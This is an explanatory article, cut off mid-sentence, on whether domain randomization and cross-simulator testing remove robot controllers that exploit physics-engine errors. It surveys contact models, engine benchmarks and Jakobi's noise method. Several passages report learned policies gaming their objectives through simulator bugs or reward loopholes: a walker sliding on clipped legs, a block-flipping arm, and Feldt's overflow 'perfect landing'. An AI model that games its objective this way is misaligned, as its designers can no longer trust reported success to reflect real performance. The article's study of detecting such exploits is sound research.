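# Do domain randomization and cross-simulator testing remove robot behaviors that exploit a simulator?

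## What are these two methods, and what are they supposed to filter out?

Roboticists often train a robot's controller in a computer simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can practice at once, and then load it onto the physical machine. Domain randomization and cross-simulator testing are techniques for making that controller work outside the simulation. Domain randomization varies the simulated physics during training. Cross-simulator methods use a different physics program, either to train the controller or to check it afterwards. Both are also reputed to weed out behaviors that succeed only because the simulated physics is wrong.

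In 2019, the YouTube channel Code Bullet tried to train a simulated walker to walk, but it learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post about systems that satisfy the letter of an objective and miss its point, uses the walker as its example of a learner exploiting a simulator bug. The post's accompanying public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes the mechanism and links to the original video, *AI Learns To Walk*, at about eight minutes. The walker ran in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics program. One leg clipped into the other, which solid legs can't do, and the overlap produced "phantom forces" that moved the body along.

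### How a policy learns from a physics engine

The policy is the learned controller, which maps what the robot senses to what it does. The physics engine is the program that computes motion and contact forces. Box2D is one example, but robotics researchers mostly use others, such as MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet and ODE. A simulator combines an engine with the robot models, sensors and settings.

Training is a loop. The policy takes in the simulated robot's joint angles, speed and so on, and puts out commands for the motors. The engine works out the resulting forces, including those between foot and floor, and advances the robot by a few milliseconds. (In a simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D that researchers built for *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the physics advances 200 times a second and the policy acts 50 times a second, so each command covers four physics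 steps.) A reward function, which the researchers write, scores each moment, for instance by forward speed minus a penalty for wasted energy. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise its expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many practice runs, or episodes. Evolutionary methods use mutation and selection instead of gradual adjustment, but they also keep whatever scores well in the simulator.

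Nothing in J refers to the real world. A meter of forward travel earns the same reward whether it comes from friction or from a force that exists only because of a simulator error. The learner finds such errors by chance, because it tries many odd motions and the physics engine computes some of them wrongly. Training then reinforces behavior that gains reward from an error and weeds out behavior that loses reward from one, so a simulator's mistakes don't simply average out in a trained policy. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, credits Koos and colleagues with proposing in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena.

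The reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the physical robot. (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments.) Exploits widen the gap, but so do many other things, which is the main reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

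### Telling an exploit from an ordinary failure

A contact artifact is a contact force or motion that the engine produces and real bodies would not. A simulator exploit is a behavior whose reward depends on an artifact. The test is to correct only the artifact and see whether the gain disappears. For the walker, that would mean fixing how Box2D handles overlapping legs and rerunning the same policy. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor the list of examples reports such a rerun. Going by those accounts, the walker is strictly only exploit-like, meaning that it looks like an exploit but its dependence on the artifact is untested. Few people would doubt that dependence here, but many gaits and grasps are much less clear.

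*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on simulated robot manipulation benchmarks, focusing on tasks in which the robot places an object in a thin-walled container. In one episode, the policy sets a can down in a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, PhysX wrongly computes a deep overlap between the can and the basket wall and pushes the two apart. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, it flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. The researchers' tool replays a recorded episode exactly, using the same motor commands, then reruns it with one engine parameter changed. In this case, the change caps how fast PhysX may separate overlapping bodies, starting a tenth of a second before the artifact. The two runs are identical up to that point, so any difference in outcome is due to the change.

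For one policy on five container tasks, the cap turned 21 of the 40 failed episodes with an artifact into successes. It also turned 10 of the 19 successful episodes with an artifact into failures. It changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact.

Those 10 lost successes come closest to exploits, since the reward in each depended on the artifact. But an ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket by chance, which isn't a learned behavior. To call something an exploit, one would want to see a gain in the policy's average over many episodes that disappears once the artifact is removed. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations also threw objects out in the same way, so this can happen without any learning.

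The correction also has to be narrow, because an overly broad one would make sound behaviors look like exploits. When Zhou and colleagues left the cap on for whole episodes, it changed the task, and success on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of its 20 episodes had contained an artifact. When they instead fixed the actual cause, a numerical threshold in PhysX's collision detection, the policy succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes on 39 other tasks, compared with 721 before the fix.

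A policy can also fail on a robot when no artifact is involved, and motors are a likely cause. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most simulators model a motor as delivering its torque instantly and in proportion to the command, while real motors lag and real gears have play in them. A policy trained only with ideal motors may lurch or fall even if the physics engine modeled every contact correctly. This may well be the bigger problem for legged robots. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes failed transfers mainly to motor dynamics and communication delays, with inaccurate ground contact as a further cause.

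Sensor error is another candidate. Real noise varies with motion, temperature and surface, and is correlated over time, whereas many simulators add plain Gaussian noise of fixed size. Other behaviors are physically sound but fragile. For example, a gait that lifts each foot two millimeters off a perfectly flat floor may involve only realistic forces, but it will still trip on a carpet.

The correction test separates these cases from exploits. Repair the contact artifact in the simulator, and a policy whose real trouble is motor lag, bad sensor readings or thin margins keeps its simulated reward. Its reward falls when someone adds the lag, the noise or the carpet. An exploit loses its reward as soon as the artifact goes. (A single policy can of course have several of these problems.)

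Loopholes in the reward function are a separate problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Flipping a block is physically realistic, so no amount of varying or correcting the simulator's physics should be expected to remove the behavior.

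Seeing a robot fall in a trial therefore isn't enough to tell why it fell. And if a training method raises the success rate on hardware, the whole improvement might come from better tolerance of delay, without the method removing any exploits.

### Pressure during training, rejection afterwards

Domain randomization means changing the simulator at random while the policy trains. For a policy that uses cameras, that can include colors and lighting. Dynamics randomization does the same for physics. At the start of each episode, the training program draws new values for masses, friction, delays and similar quantities, and the policy has to earn its reward under those values. Freethink's *These robot legs taught themselves to walk* describes a pair of robot legs at Berkeley whose simulated training sometimes included a more slippery floor or a load to carry. The values usually stay fixed within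 an episode, and Muratore and colleagues give a practical reason: if the cubes in a stack are resized halfway through a run, they lose contact or intersect, which creates artificial movement. The basic idea predates deep learning. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot with noise added to the simulation, and Buckingham and Bongard (2017), in *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, credit the noise with obscuring details that evolution might otherwise have exploited. The hope is that a simulator artifact that raises reward only at particular settings will raise it less on average across many.

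Dynamics randomization varies the parameters of a physics engine, while a simulator ensemble trains one policy in several different engines and requires it to do well in all of them. Engines differ in their numerical solvers and in their contact models, the rules for computing forces between touching bodies, so a spurious force in one may be absent from another. Buckingham and Bongard describe an early experiment by Celis and Bongard, who evolved four-legged robots to succeed in two simulators with different approximations of physical law. They suggest that this might stop evolution from exploiting inaccuracies unique to one simulator, and that the resulting controllers might then transfer well to reality. Celis and Bongard did not test that transfer.

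In a cross-engine test, which roboticists often call sim-to-sim, a researcher runs the trained policy unchanged in an engine it has never trained in and discards it if the robot falls over. Engines differ enough to make this a real test. Muratore and colleagues mention notable differences when they moved a policy between the Vortex and Bullet engines in either direction.

When a policy falls in the new engine, the fault may lie in the policy or in the engine's model of the robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* used a cross-engine test to check the model. The researchers had built their own MuJoCo model of the ANYmal D robot, and they required in advance that an already released walking policy walk in it. They had reason to doubt the model because they could not obtain the learned motor model that the simulator Isaac Lab uses to drive the robot's joints, and they had picked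 four constants, for friction, contact timing and the joints, from a grid of 108 combinations. If the policy had fallen, they would have had to suspect their model, whereas a developer who uses a cross-engine test as a filter would blame the policy for the same fall.

Cross-simulator testing can reject a sound policy because the second simulator is at fault (a false alarm), or pass a policy that relies on an artifact both simulators share (a miss).

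Dynamics randomization and ensembles act during training. They lower the reward an exploit receives, which gives a sound gait a chance to overtake it, but they could also favor an exploit that scores well under every setting. A cross-engine test doesn't change the policy. If all ten candidates slide along on hooked legs, a perfect test rejects all ten and the developer has nothing to put on the robot. A developer who keeps adjusting the reward and retraining until a policy passes has made the second engine part of the selection, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first try.

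### What would count as evidence

To show that a filter removes exploits, researchers have to know which policies contained exploits before the filter was applied. For a cross-engine test, they can train a batch of policies, use the correction test to label each one as an exploit or not, then run the same policies in the second engine and compare the results. If 20 of 100 policies are exploits, and the cross-engine test rejects 15 of those 20 along with 30 of the other 80, it has caught three quarters of the exploits and missed five. The other 30 rejections are false alarms if those policies were sound, but not if they had some other fault that would have shown up on the robot.

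Dynamics randomization and ensembles need a different comparison because they produce new policies that can't be matched one to one with the originals. Researchers would have to train two batches of policies with the same robot, reward and training budget, one with the method and one without, and put both through the correction test. The exploit count for the batch trained with the method has to include any that appear only under randomization.

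Most experiments measure how well a policy walks or grasps on a robot, or how well it performs in another physics engine. Those are the right measurements for someone who wants a working robot, but they can be used to count exploits only where someone has first shown that exploits existed.

Zhou and colleagues show how to count artifacts, but not how to filter them out. In fresh runs of one policy on the five container tasks, 12 of 100 episodes contained an artifact in the released engine and none did in the repaired one, while successes rose from 89 to 98. The researchers changed only the engine, not the policy, so the drop in artifacts measures the effect of the repair. Their results also suggest that software shouldn't do the counting alone. On the can-and-basket task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, fewer than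 a third of the flags checked were real artifacts.

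## How do physics engines compute contact, and where do they disagree?

All physics engines simplify contact, and it matters which simplifications they share, because a second engine can expose an exploit only if it doesn't have the error behind it. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock. Nobody can compute that for a whole robot, so engines reproduce only the visible results, such as solid bodies not passing through each other and rubbing surfaces losing energy. In each time step, the engine works out how the robot would move if nothing touched it, finds where bodies touch or overlap, computes forces there, and advances the bodies to the next time step. Artifacts can enter at any of these stages.

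### Contact as a spring

The simplest contact model is the penalty method. Where two bodies overlap, the engine inserts a spring that pushes them apart, and it removes the spring once they separate. *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009), a doctoral thesis about running one robot model in many engines, describes the method as simple to program but not very robust, because its stability depends on well-chosen spring constants.

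The spring force exists only while the bodies overlap, so some penetration is unavoidable. With a spring stiffness of 30,000 newtons per meter, a 30 kg robot standing on one foot sinks about a centimeter into the floor. A grasp could exploit this penetration, because once a fingertip has sunk into the edge of a box, the engine may apply forces to it from directions in which a real box has no surface.

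A spring can also create energy. Suppose a 3 kg foot lands at 1 meter per second on an undamped spring of the same stiffness, and leave out gravity. The crudest way to advance the motion, explicit Euler, computes the new depth x′ and speed v′ entirely from the old ones:

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − h(k/m)x

Here h is the time step, k is the stiffness and m is the mass. The foot and spring together have energy E = ½mv² + ½kx². If one puts the new values into that formula, the mixed terms cancel and leave

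E′ = (1 + h²k/m)E

With a step of 1 millisecond, h²k/m is 0.001² × 30,000 / 3 = 0.01, so the energy grows by 1% in every step. This happens because each force is slightly out of date, which makes it too weak while the foot sinks in and too strong while it comes back out. A bounce lasts half an oscillation, or π√(m/k) = 31.4 milliseconds. The foot therefore leaves the ground after about 31 steps with 1.01³¹ ≈ 1.36 times its landing energy, an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 joules. A policy rewarded for speed or height could gain this extra energy by stamping. Three such bounces, with no energy lost in between, would multiply the energy by 2.5.

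Real engines are less crude than this example. Here, a damper of 30 newton-seconds per meter, about a twentieth of what would prevent the bounce, cancels the gain. Beker and colleagues note that most simulators also use a better integrator, which updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to move the body. On the same undamped spring, the energy then varies by about 5% during the bounce but doesn't build up. A smaller time step also helps, but explicit Euler still adds about 17% per bounce at half a millisecond.

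### Contact as a rule

Many engines do without the spring. They state a rule that contact has to obey and solve for forces that obey it. For the force perpendicular to the surface, the rule is the Signorini condition:

0 ≤ f ⊥ v ≥ 0

Here f is the pushing force, v is the speed at which the two bodies separate, and ⊥ means at least one of f and v must be zero. The floor can push but not pull, and it stops pushing as soon as the foot lifts off. Mathematicians call this kind of condition a complementarity condition.

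In theory, a hard constraint of this kind rules out penetration. But the engine only checks the scene once per step, so a fast foot can be above the floor at one step and inside it at the next. *Contact Models in Robotics*, a survey by Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), describes the usual remedy, in which the engine adds a separating speed in proportion to the overlap. Clearing a 1-centimeter overlap within one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 2.5 meters per second. The can that flew out of the basket in Zhou and colleagues' replays got its speed from PhysX pushing overlapping bodies apart. A gait could get a similar push by driving a toe into the floor.

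Impulse methods change velocities directly instead of computing forces. Stopping a 3 kg foot that lands at 1 meter per second takes an impulse of 3 newton-seconds, and making it bounce takes more. Boeing rates these methods as faster and simpler than constraint methods, but poor at resting and continuous contact. A resting foot is likely to jitter because the method treats its contact with the floor as a series of tiny collisions. A policy could then slide a supposedly planted foot while it is barely touching the floor.

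### Friction, where the engines part ways

Coulomb's law says that friction can't exceed the pushing force times a coefficient μ. If one draws the allowed forces as arrows from the contact point, they fill a cone. A further rule, the maximum dissipation principle, makes sliding friction point straight against the motion. Together with the Signorini condition, these rules produce a problem that is hard to solve quickly, and most engines give up part of it. Le Lidec and colleagues sort the common contact models by what they keep:

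| Contact model | Used in | Sliding bodies push only while touching | Same friction limit in every direction | Sliding friction directly opposes motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (LCP) | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | yes | no | no |
| Cone (CCP) | MuJoCo, Drake | no | yes | yes |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | yes | yes | no |
| Full nonlinear (NCP) | research solvers | yes | yes | yes |

(DART, Drake and RaiSim are engines that their developers wrote with robots in mind.)

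The linear model replaces the cone with a pyramid, usually with four sides. Friction can then reach its limit along each of two axes separately, so on the diagonal it can reach √2 times the limit, or 41% too much. In a test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube that should have slid in a straight line veered to the side. A legged robot could exploit the extra friction by pushing off at 45 degrees to the engine's friction axes, and a gripper could align its fingers the same way. Pyramids with more sides shrink the error but take longer to compute.

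MuJoCo and Drake keep the round friction cone, but their model has a different flaw, which is that two bodies can push on each other across a gap when a contact slides. The gap equals the time step times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed, so it shrinks in proportion to the time step. At 2 meters per second, with μ at 0.4 and a 5-millisecond step, the gap is 4 millimeters. Le Lidec and colleagues found that a sliding cube bounced up and down under this model and lost energy at the wrong rate. The same error would give a gait that drags its feet ground clearance that the robot's own motion did not produce. Le Lidec and colleagues add that roboticists still disagree about whether the error matters in practice.

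MuJoCo also softens its contacts, letting each one yield a little under load instead of enforcing the rule exactly. This guarantees a single answer and makes it easier to compute. Le Lidec and colleagues write that MuJoCo's choice of softness has "no physical justification" and serves only numerical purposes. Sideways softness is the bigger problem for robots, because a loaded foot that should stick can creep instead. SimBenchmark, an online comparison by two of RaiSim's developers, lists consistent slip as a limitation of MuJoCo that legged-robot simulations have to correct for afterwards. A robot could lean on its feet and drift along without lifting them. Creep would usually spoil a grasp, but a hand whose task is to turn an object could benefit from fingertips that slide slowly under a steady load.

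RaiSim's model removes the gap under sliding contacts, but the resulting friction is not quite opposite to the motion. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, the dragged cube slid faster than it should have.

Even the full problem can have more than one solution. When a cube rests on its four lower corners, many combinations of friction forces keep it still. Some solvers pick combinations in which the corners pull against each other, as if the floor were stretching the cube. The motion is the same, so a walking robot gains nothing from these forces. But Le Lidec and colleagues point out that real force sensors may not register them. A policy that is rewarded for firm fingertip pressure, or uses the pressure as an input, could come to depend on these forces.

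### Unfinished sums and long time steps

The contact forces at one foot affect those at the other, so a common type of solver corrects the forces one contact at a time, using the latest values for the rest. It repeats this until the forces barely change between rounds or it reaches a set limit. The default limit is 10 rounds in Bullet and 20 in ODE, according to *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* (Chung and Pollard, 2016).

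That many rounds may be too few when a heavy body rests on a light one. Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 gram cube. Solvers that handle contacts one at a time had not converged after 10,000 rounds and produced unrealistic motion, while solvers that handle all the contacts together worked. A mass ratio of a million to one is far larger than a robot would normally involve, and accuracy improved as the two masses became more similar. But a hand with light finger segments holding a heavy object presents a milder version of the same problem. If the solver stops before it converges, bodies can overlap or slide when they shouldn't, and a grasp could come to rely on either error.

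The time step can matter more than any of this. In 2015 Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, put the same models into Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. (Havok is a game engine, and they had to leave it out of the grasping test.) In that test, a simulated arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom clenches its fingers around a capsule and swings it about. They looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end:

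| Engine | Longest step that kept the grasp |
|---|---|
| Bullet | 1/32 ms |
| ODE | 1/4 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |

Each trial doubled the previous trial's time step, so the figures are accurate only to within a factor of two, but those for MuJoCo and Bullet differ by a factor of about 500. All four engines kept hold of the capsule at short enough steps, so their contact models agreed about this grasp and only the long steps made their results differ. For comparison, the ANYmal D simulator mentioned earlier takes 5-millisecond steps.

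Erez and colleagues disclose that they developed MuJoCo. Their choice of joint dampers may also have widened the gap between MuJoCo and Bullet. To keep the comparison uniform, they gave Bullet a simple damper in the finger joints, although they thought Bullet's built-in one was probably more stable. MuJoCo used its built-in damper, which is of a more stable type. Some of Bullet's trouble may therefore have come from the joints rather than the contacts.

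A dropped capsule can distort training even though it isn't an exploit. Once the ordinary grasp fails in simulation, the robot will learn whatever odd grip still holds.

The broader accuracy test compared each engine at ordinary time steps with the same engine at a step of 1/64 millisecond. MuJoCo did best, in most cases by orders of magnitude. The test measures how accurately an engine solves its own equations, so it can't detect errors in the equations themselves. For example, it can't detect MuJoCo's creep, because the reference run would creep too.

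### Exploits that people caught

So far we have described what a policy could do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best source on what learners have actually done. It collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

The oldest contact exploits in it come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The integrator added energy, as it did with the stamping foot, although no contact was involved. His jumping creatures did exploit contact. When one knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together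 in a certain way, a bug in the collision code threw it into the air. Like the Box2D walker with its hooked legs, these creatures exploited an engine that mishandled a body colliding with itself.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few cells. The steps were then so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cells back out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. In the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.

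In most of these cases, people could see that the motion was impossible, but a suspicious score can also reveal an exploit. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics. The controllers were braking so hard that the force value became too large to store and wrapped around to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. A gait that gains 5% from a little creep would escape both checks because neither its motion nor its score would look unusual.

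The researchers then repaired their simulators, which is close to the correction test. After Sims patched his, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that didn't break the laws of physics, and the NERO robots went back to walking around walls. These accounts describe what evolved after the repairs, but not how the old creatures performed under the repaired physics. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step, but it also raised the minimum size of a creature, which would have ruled out the tiny bodies regardless of the physics.

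The collection also doesn't show how common such exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions. They note that researchers usually fix the bug and move on, so most cases are probably never published.

### The same scene in several engines

Boeing's thesis contains an early and fairly broad benchmark of physics engines. Its abstract gives the number of engines as thirteen, but the benchmark chapter covers seven: PhysX, Bullet, ODE, JigLib, Tokamak, True Axis and Newton Dynamics (which is different from the recent robotics simulator Newton). Each engine ran simple scenes with falling, bouncing, sliding, linked and stacked objects.

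No engine did well on every test. True Axis modeled bounces best and friction worst. To test friction, Boeing tilted a slope until a box on it began to slide. Newton Dynamics came closest to the correct angles, while in PhysX the box started sliding too late. But Newton Dynamics had about 30 times the error of the other engines in keeping a chain together. Boeing also dropped 64 small balls into a pit shaped like an upside-down pyramid. At 100 steps per second, balls fell through the walls in PhysX, ODE and Tokamak. Bullet contained them at that rate but not at 15 steps per second. Boeing allows that PhysX and ODE might have passed with a different test setup. He concluded that a controller developed in one engine would probably come to depend on that engine's mistakes, and he went on to evolve walking controllers in several engines at once.

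Chung and Pollard tuned Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE before comparing them, so that differences would not simply reflect poor settings. They calculated by hand how many times a cube should tip over as it rolls down slopes of 0 to 30 degrees, and searched for the settings in each engine that came closest to those numbers. The results still differed a good deal. In Bullet, the cube lost most of its spin at the first impact on the 26-degree slope, and it rolled fewer times there than on a gentler one. In ODE, it rolled twice on the 21-degree slope, where it should have rolled once. In MuJoCo, with one of the engine's two integrators, the cube tipped over on flat ground even though its starting spin was chosen to be just too weak for that.

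They then pushed the cube across a flat floor in every direction. In one Bullet run it came to rest balanced on an edge, and a stacking or grasping policy might exploit that kind of sticking. MuJoCo had done best overall on the slopes, but the settings that produced those results left its contacts underdamped, and its results on the flat floor were erratic. Tuning an engine to get one behavior right can evidently create artifacts in another.

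SimBenchmark ran seven tests on RaiSim, Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART, from a single rolling object to the ANYmal robot. It reports that ODE and DART failed to reproduce sliding under certain conditions, and that positions drifted in Bullet without a separate correction. RaiSim, which SimBenchmark's developers also built, came first in four of the seven. MuJoCo likewise came first in the robotics tests that its own developers designed, so SimBenchmark's rankings deserve less trust than the specific failures, which other people can check.

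Chung and Pollard mention a comparison by Peters and Hsu in which the four engines in the robot simulator Gazebo differed on simple benchmarks but produced similar trajectories for a walking robot, the most complex scene. An ordinary gait may not depend much on the points where engines disagree, but an exploit is more likely to.

### Comparisons with a real arm

The studies above compare engines with each other or with a calculation. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, compared them with a real robot arm, which they filmed with 24 motion-capture cameras accurate to a millimeter. They ran the same commands in MuJoCo, PyBullet (which is built on Bullet) and V-REP (which offers a choice of engines), mostly with default settings.

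Several engines followed the real arm closely while it touched nothing, but no usable simulation reproduced what happened when it pushed a plastic cube. The real cube moved 9.75 centimeters and stayed almost perfectly level. The simulated cube moved 11.4 centimeters in MuJoCo and 8.7 in one of V-REP's versions of Bullet, but in both it also tipped 90 degrees. In the other usable simulations it hardly moved. In PyBullet the gripper passed over the cube without touching it, so that failure came from the arm's path and isn't evidence about how PyBullet computes contact.

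*Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (Collins, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used an optimizer to adjust masses, friction, joint limits and the time step to bring each simulation closer to recordings of the real arm. The lowest error on each of ten tasks fell by between 14% and 91%. Before tuning, one default setup in PyBullet had a final error of around 500 meters on two tasks with rolling objects. An object falls about that far in ten seconds, so the objects had presumably dropped out of the scene.

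Tuning didn't make the engines agree. Newton Dynamics remained the best for arm movements without an object, PyBullet for three of the four tasks with rolling objects, and ODE for the two tasks with plastic and wooden cuboids. Even the best engine for each task was still off by roughly 4 to 10 centimeters. The optimizer scored only positions, and for objects only the final position, so a simulated push could score well with the wrong forces if the object ended up in the right place.

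### Which errors a second engine can expose

Engines differ in the design choices that cause excess friction in diagonal directions, floating during sliding, slow creep, sudden pushes when bodies overlap, and solver calculations that stop before converging. A behavior that depends on one of these effects has a fair chance of failing in another engine.

However, an engine's name is a poor guide to how much contact behavior will change after a switch. Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART all use the linear friction model, so moving a policy from PhysX to Bullet may leave the extra grip in place, while moving it to MuJoCo removes the pyramid and introduces creep. Chung and Pollard found that Bullet's results closely matched DART's when both used the same type of solver. Two solvers within Bullet gave different results, although the documentation describes one as just an optimized version of the other.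 Settings also matter. In the 2018 comparison by Collins and colleagues, Bullet's total error, summed over all time steps, was 46 meters in PyBullet and more than 130 meters in V-REP, where the default time step was five times as long.

Engines also share code for finding contacts. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE all use the collision library libccd. If the collision code gets a contact point's position or direction wrong, even an accurate solver will compute the force for the wrong contact. Beker and colleagues cite a study by Kenny Erleben of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test case. These errors are especially likely at the sharp edges of meshes, which is a concern for grasping.

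A developer may not need a second engine to detect artifacts that shrink with the time step. The developer can rerun the policy in the same engine at a tenth of the time step, with the policy still acting at its usual rate. Floating, overlap kicks and energy added by the integrator should then shrink. If the reward falls too, that suggests the policy was exploiting them. This check is less specific than correcting one artifact, but it doesn't require rebuilding the robot in another engine.

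Two engines can agree and both be wrong. A pushed cube tipped over in both MuJoCo and V-REP's Bullet but stayed level in reality, so a policy that learned in MuJoCo to topple cubes with that push could pass a test in Bullet and then fail on the real arm. A policy that correctly learned to slide the cube might fail in both engines.

Some errors are common to all the engines in these comparisons because they come from shared assumptions rather than from how each engine solves for contact forces. The engines treat bodies as perfectly rigid and usually compute forces at a few points, whereas a rubber sole or fingertip flattens and spreads the load over a patch. Some contact models include such a patch, but these studies didn't test them. A single contact point with plain Coulomb friction doesn't resist twisting, so a robot with ball-shaped feet could pivot on one foot without resistance in any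 engine that uses this model, and switching between such engines wouldn't reveal the error. All the engines also simplify friction, usually to a fixed coefficient for each pair of surfaces.

Boeing found another shared error when he stacked three spheres directly on top of one another. Real spheres would roll off, but in all seven engines they stayed up. This is mathematically correct for perfect spheres that are perfectly aligned, and he attributed it to the lack of random noise in the simulations. A policy that learned to balance objects this way would pass a test in all seven engines, but a slight random nudge would bring the stack down.

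## Why should randomized dynamics remove an exploit, and when can they not?

A policy that depends on Boeing's stack of spheres can't earn its reward reliably once random nudges start. Jakobi (1997) turned this idea into a general method in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. He was evolving neural networks to control real robots and wanted simulations that were easy to write and fast to run. Such simulations contain many errors, so he asked what would stop evolution from relying on them.

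### Jakobi's argument

Jakobi divides a simulation into two parts. The base set consists of the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The developer models these approximately. The implementation aspects are everything else in the program. They exist because the simulation has to return some value, and they correspond to nothing in reality. Contact artifacts are implementation aspects, since no real basket throws a can away at 22 meters per second.

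He argues that a controller will work on the real robot if it relies only on the base set and tolerates errors in the simulation's model of that set. To push evolution toward such controllers, the developer varies the implementation aspects at random from trial to trial, enough to make them unreliable. The developer also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong. Each controller's fitness is its average score over several trials. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect does well in some trials and badly in others, so one that ignores these aspects should outscore it.

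The changes have to happen from one trial to the next, because noise within each trial isn't enough. In 1995, Jakobi and two colleagues gave a simulation more noise than the real robot had, at the same level in every trial. Controllers evolved that used the extra noise to score well, and they failed badly on the robot. Evolution can exploit noise that is always present, just as it can exploit any other reliable feature of a simulation.

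Jakobi tested the method on two robots. The Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimeters across, had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on its left or right, and turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulation replaced the T-junction with two separate straight corridors, and moved the robot from the first to the middle of the second, facing the wall. Behind the robot, where the real junction would have been, the infrared sensors returned high, low or random values depending on the trial. On the real robot, an evolved controller turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13.

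The other robot carried a camera and had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square while lamps flashed overhead. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Controllers that his colleagues had evolved on the physical robot were about 80% reliable in favorable light but failed completely under the flashing lamps.

These are impressive transfer results, but Jakobi did not evolve comparison controllers in the same simulations without the random changes, so they don't show how many controllers would otherwise have exploited an error. Neither task involved feet or fingers that had to grip anything.

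He also points out that implementation aspects are often by-products of the modeling and hard to spot, which is the main practical difficulty. A developer who doesn't know that an engine gives too much grip on the diagonal won't think to vary that grip.

### Averaging over physics parameters

Jakobi's method asks the developer to vary everything the simulator gets wrong. Modern dynamics randomization is usually narrower. It varies the parameters of a physics engine and trains the policy to maximize its average return:

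J(π) = E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is the list of physics parameters for one episode, p is the distribution the developer chooses for them, and J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those parameters.

A made-up example shows how randomizing friction can remove an exploit. Suppose a sound gait earns a return of 8 at every friction value, while an exploit earns 12 when the friction coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.8, and 2 otherwise. With the coefficient fixed at 0.75, training favors the exploit. If the coefficient varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, the exploit works in only one sixth of the draws. Its average return is then 12 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/6 = 3.67, so training favors the sound gait.

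If the window covers a share w of the draws, the exploit earns 2 + 10w on average, which is more than 8 only if w is above 60%. Whether randomization removes the exploit therefore depends heavily on the range. If the developer varied friction only between 0.69 and 0.81, the window would cover five sixths of the draws, and the exploit would earn 10.33 on average.

Varying several parameters at once makes an exploit that depends on more than one of them work less often. Suppose it works only when friction and body mass each fall within a window that covers 70% of the draws. If only one of them is randomized, the exploit averages 9, which is enough for it to survive. If both vary independently, the two conditions hold together in only 49% of episodes, and the average drops to 6.9.

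### Too few draws

A training program can only sample a limited number of parameter settings, and an exploit may do well on those by luck. Suppose the program in the friction example draws a single coefficient and keeps whichever behavior scores better there. One time in six, the draw lands in the window and the exploit wins with 12; otherwise the sound gait wins with 8. The winning score averages 8.67, although neither behavior averages more than 8 over the full range. With two draws, the exploit wins only if both land in the window, which happens one time in 36, and the average winning score exceeds 8 by only 0.11 instead of 0.67.

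Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overstatement the simulation optimization bias. For n draws, it is

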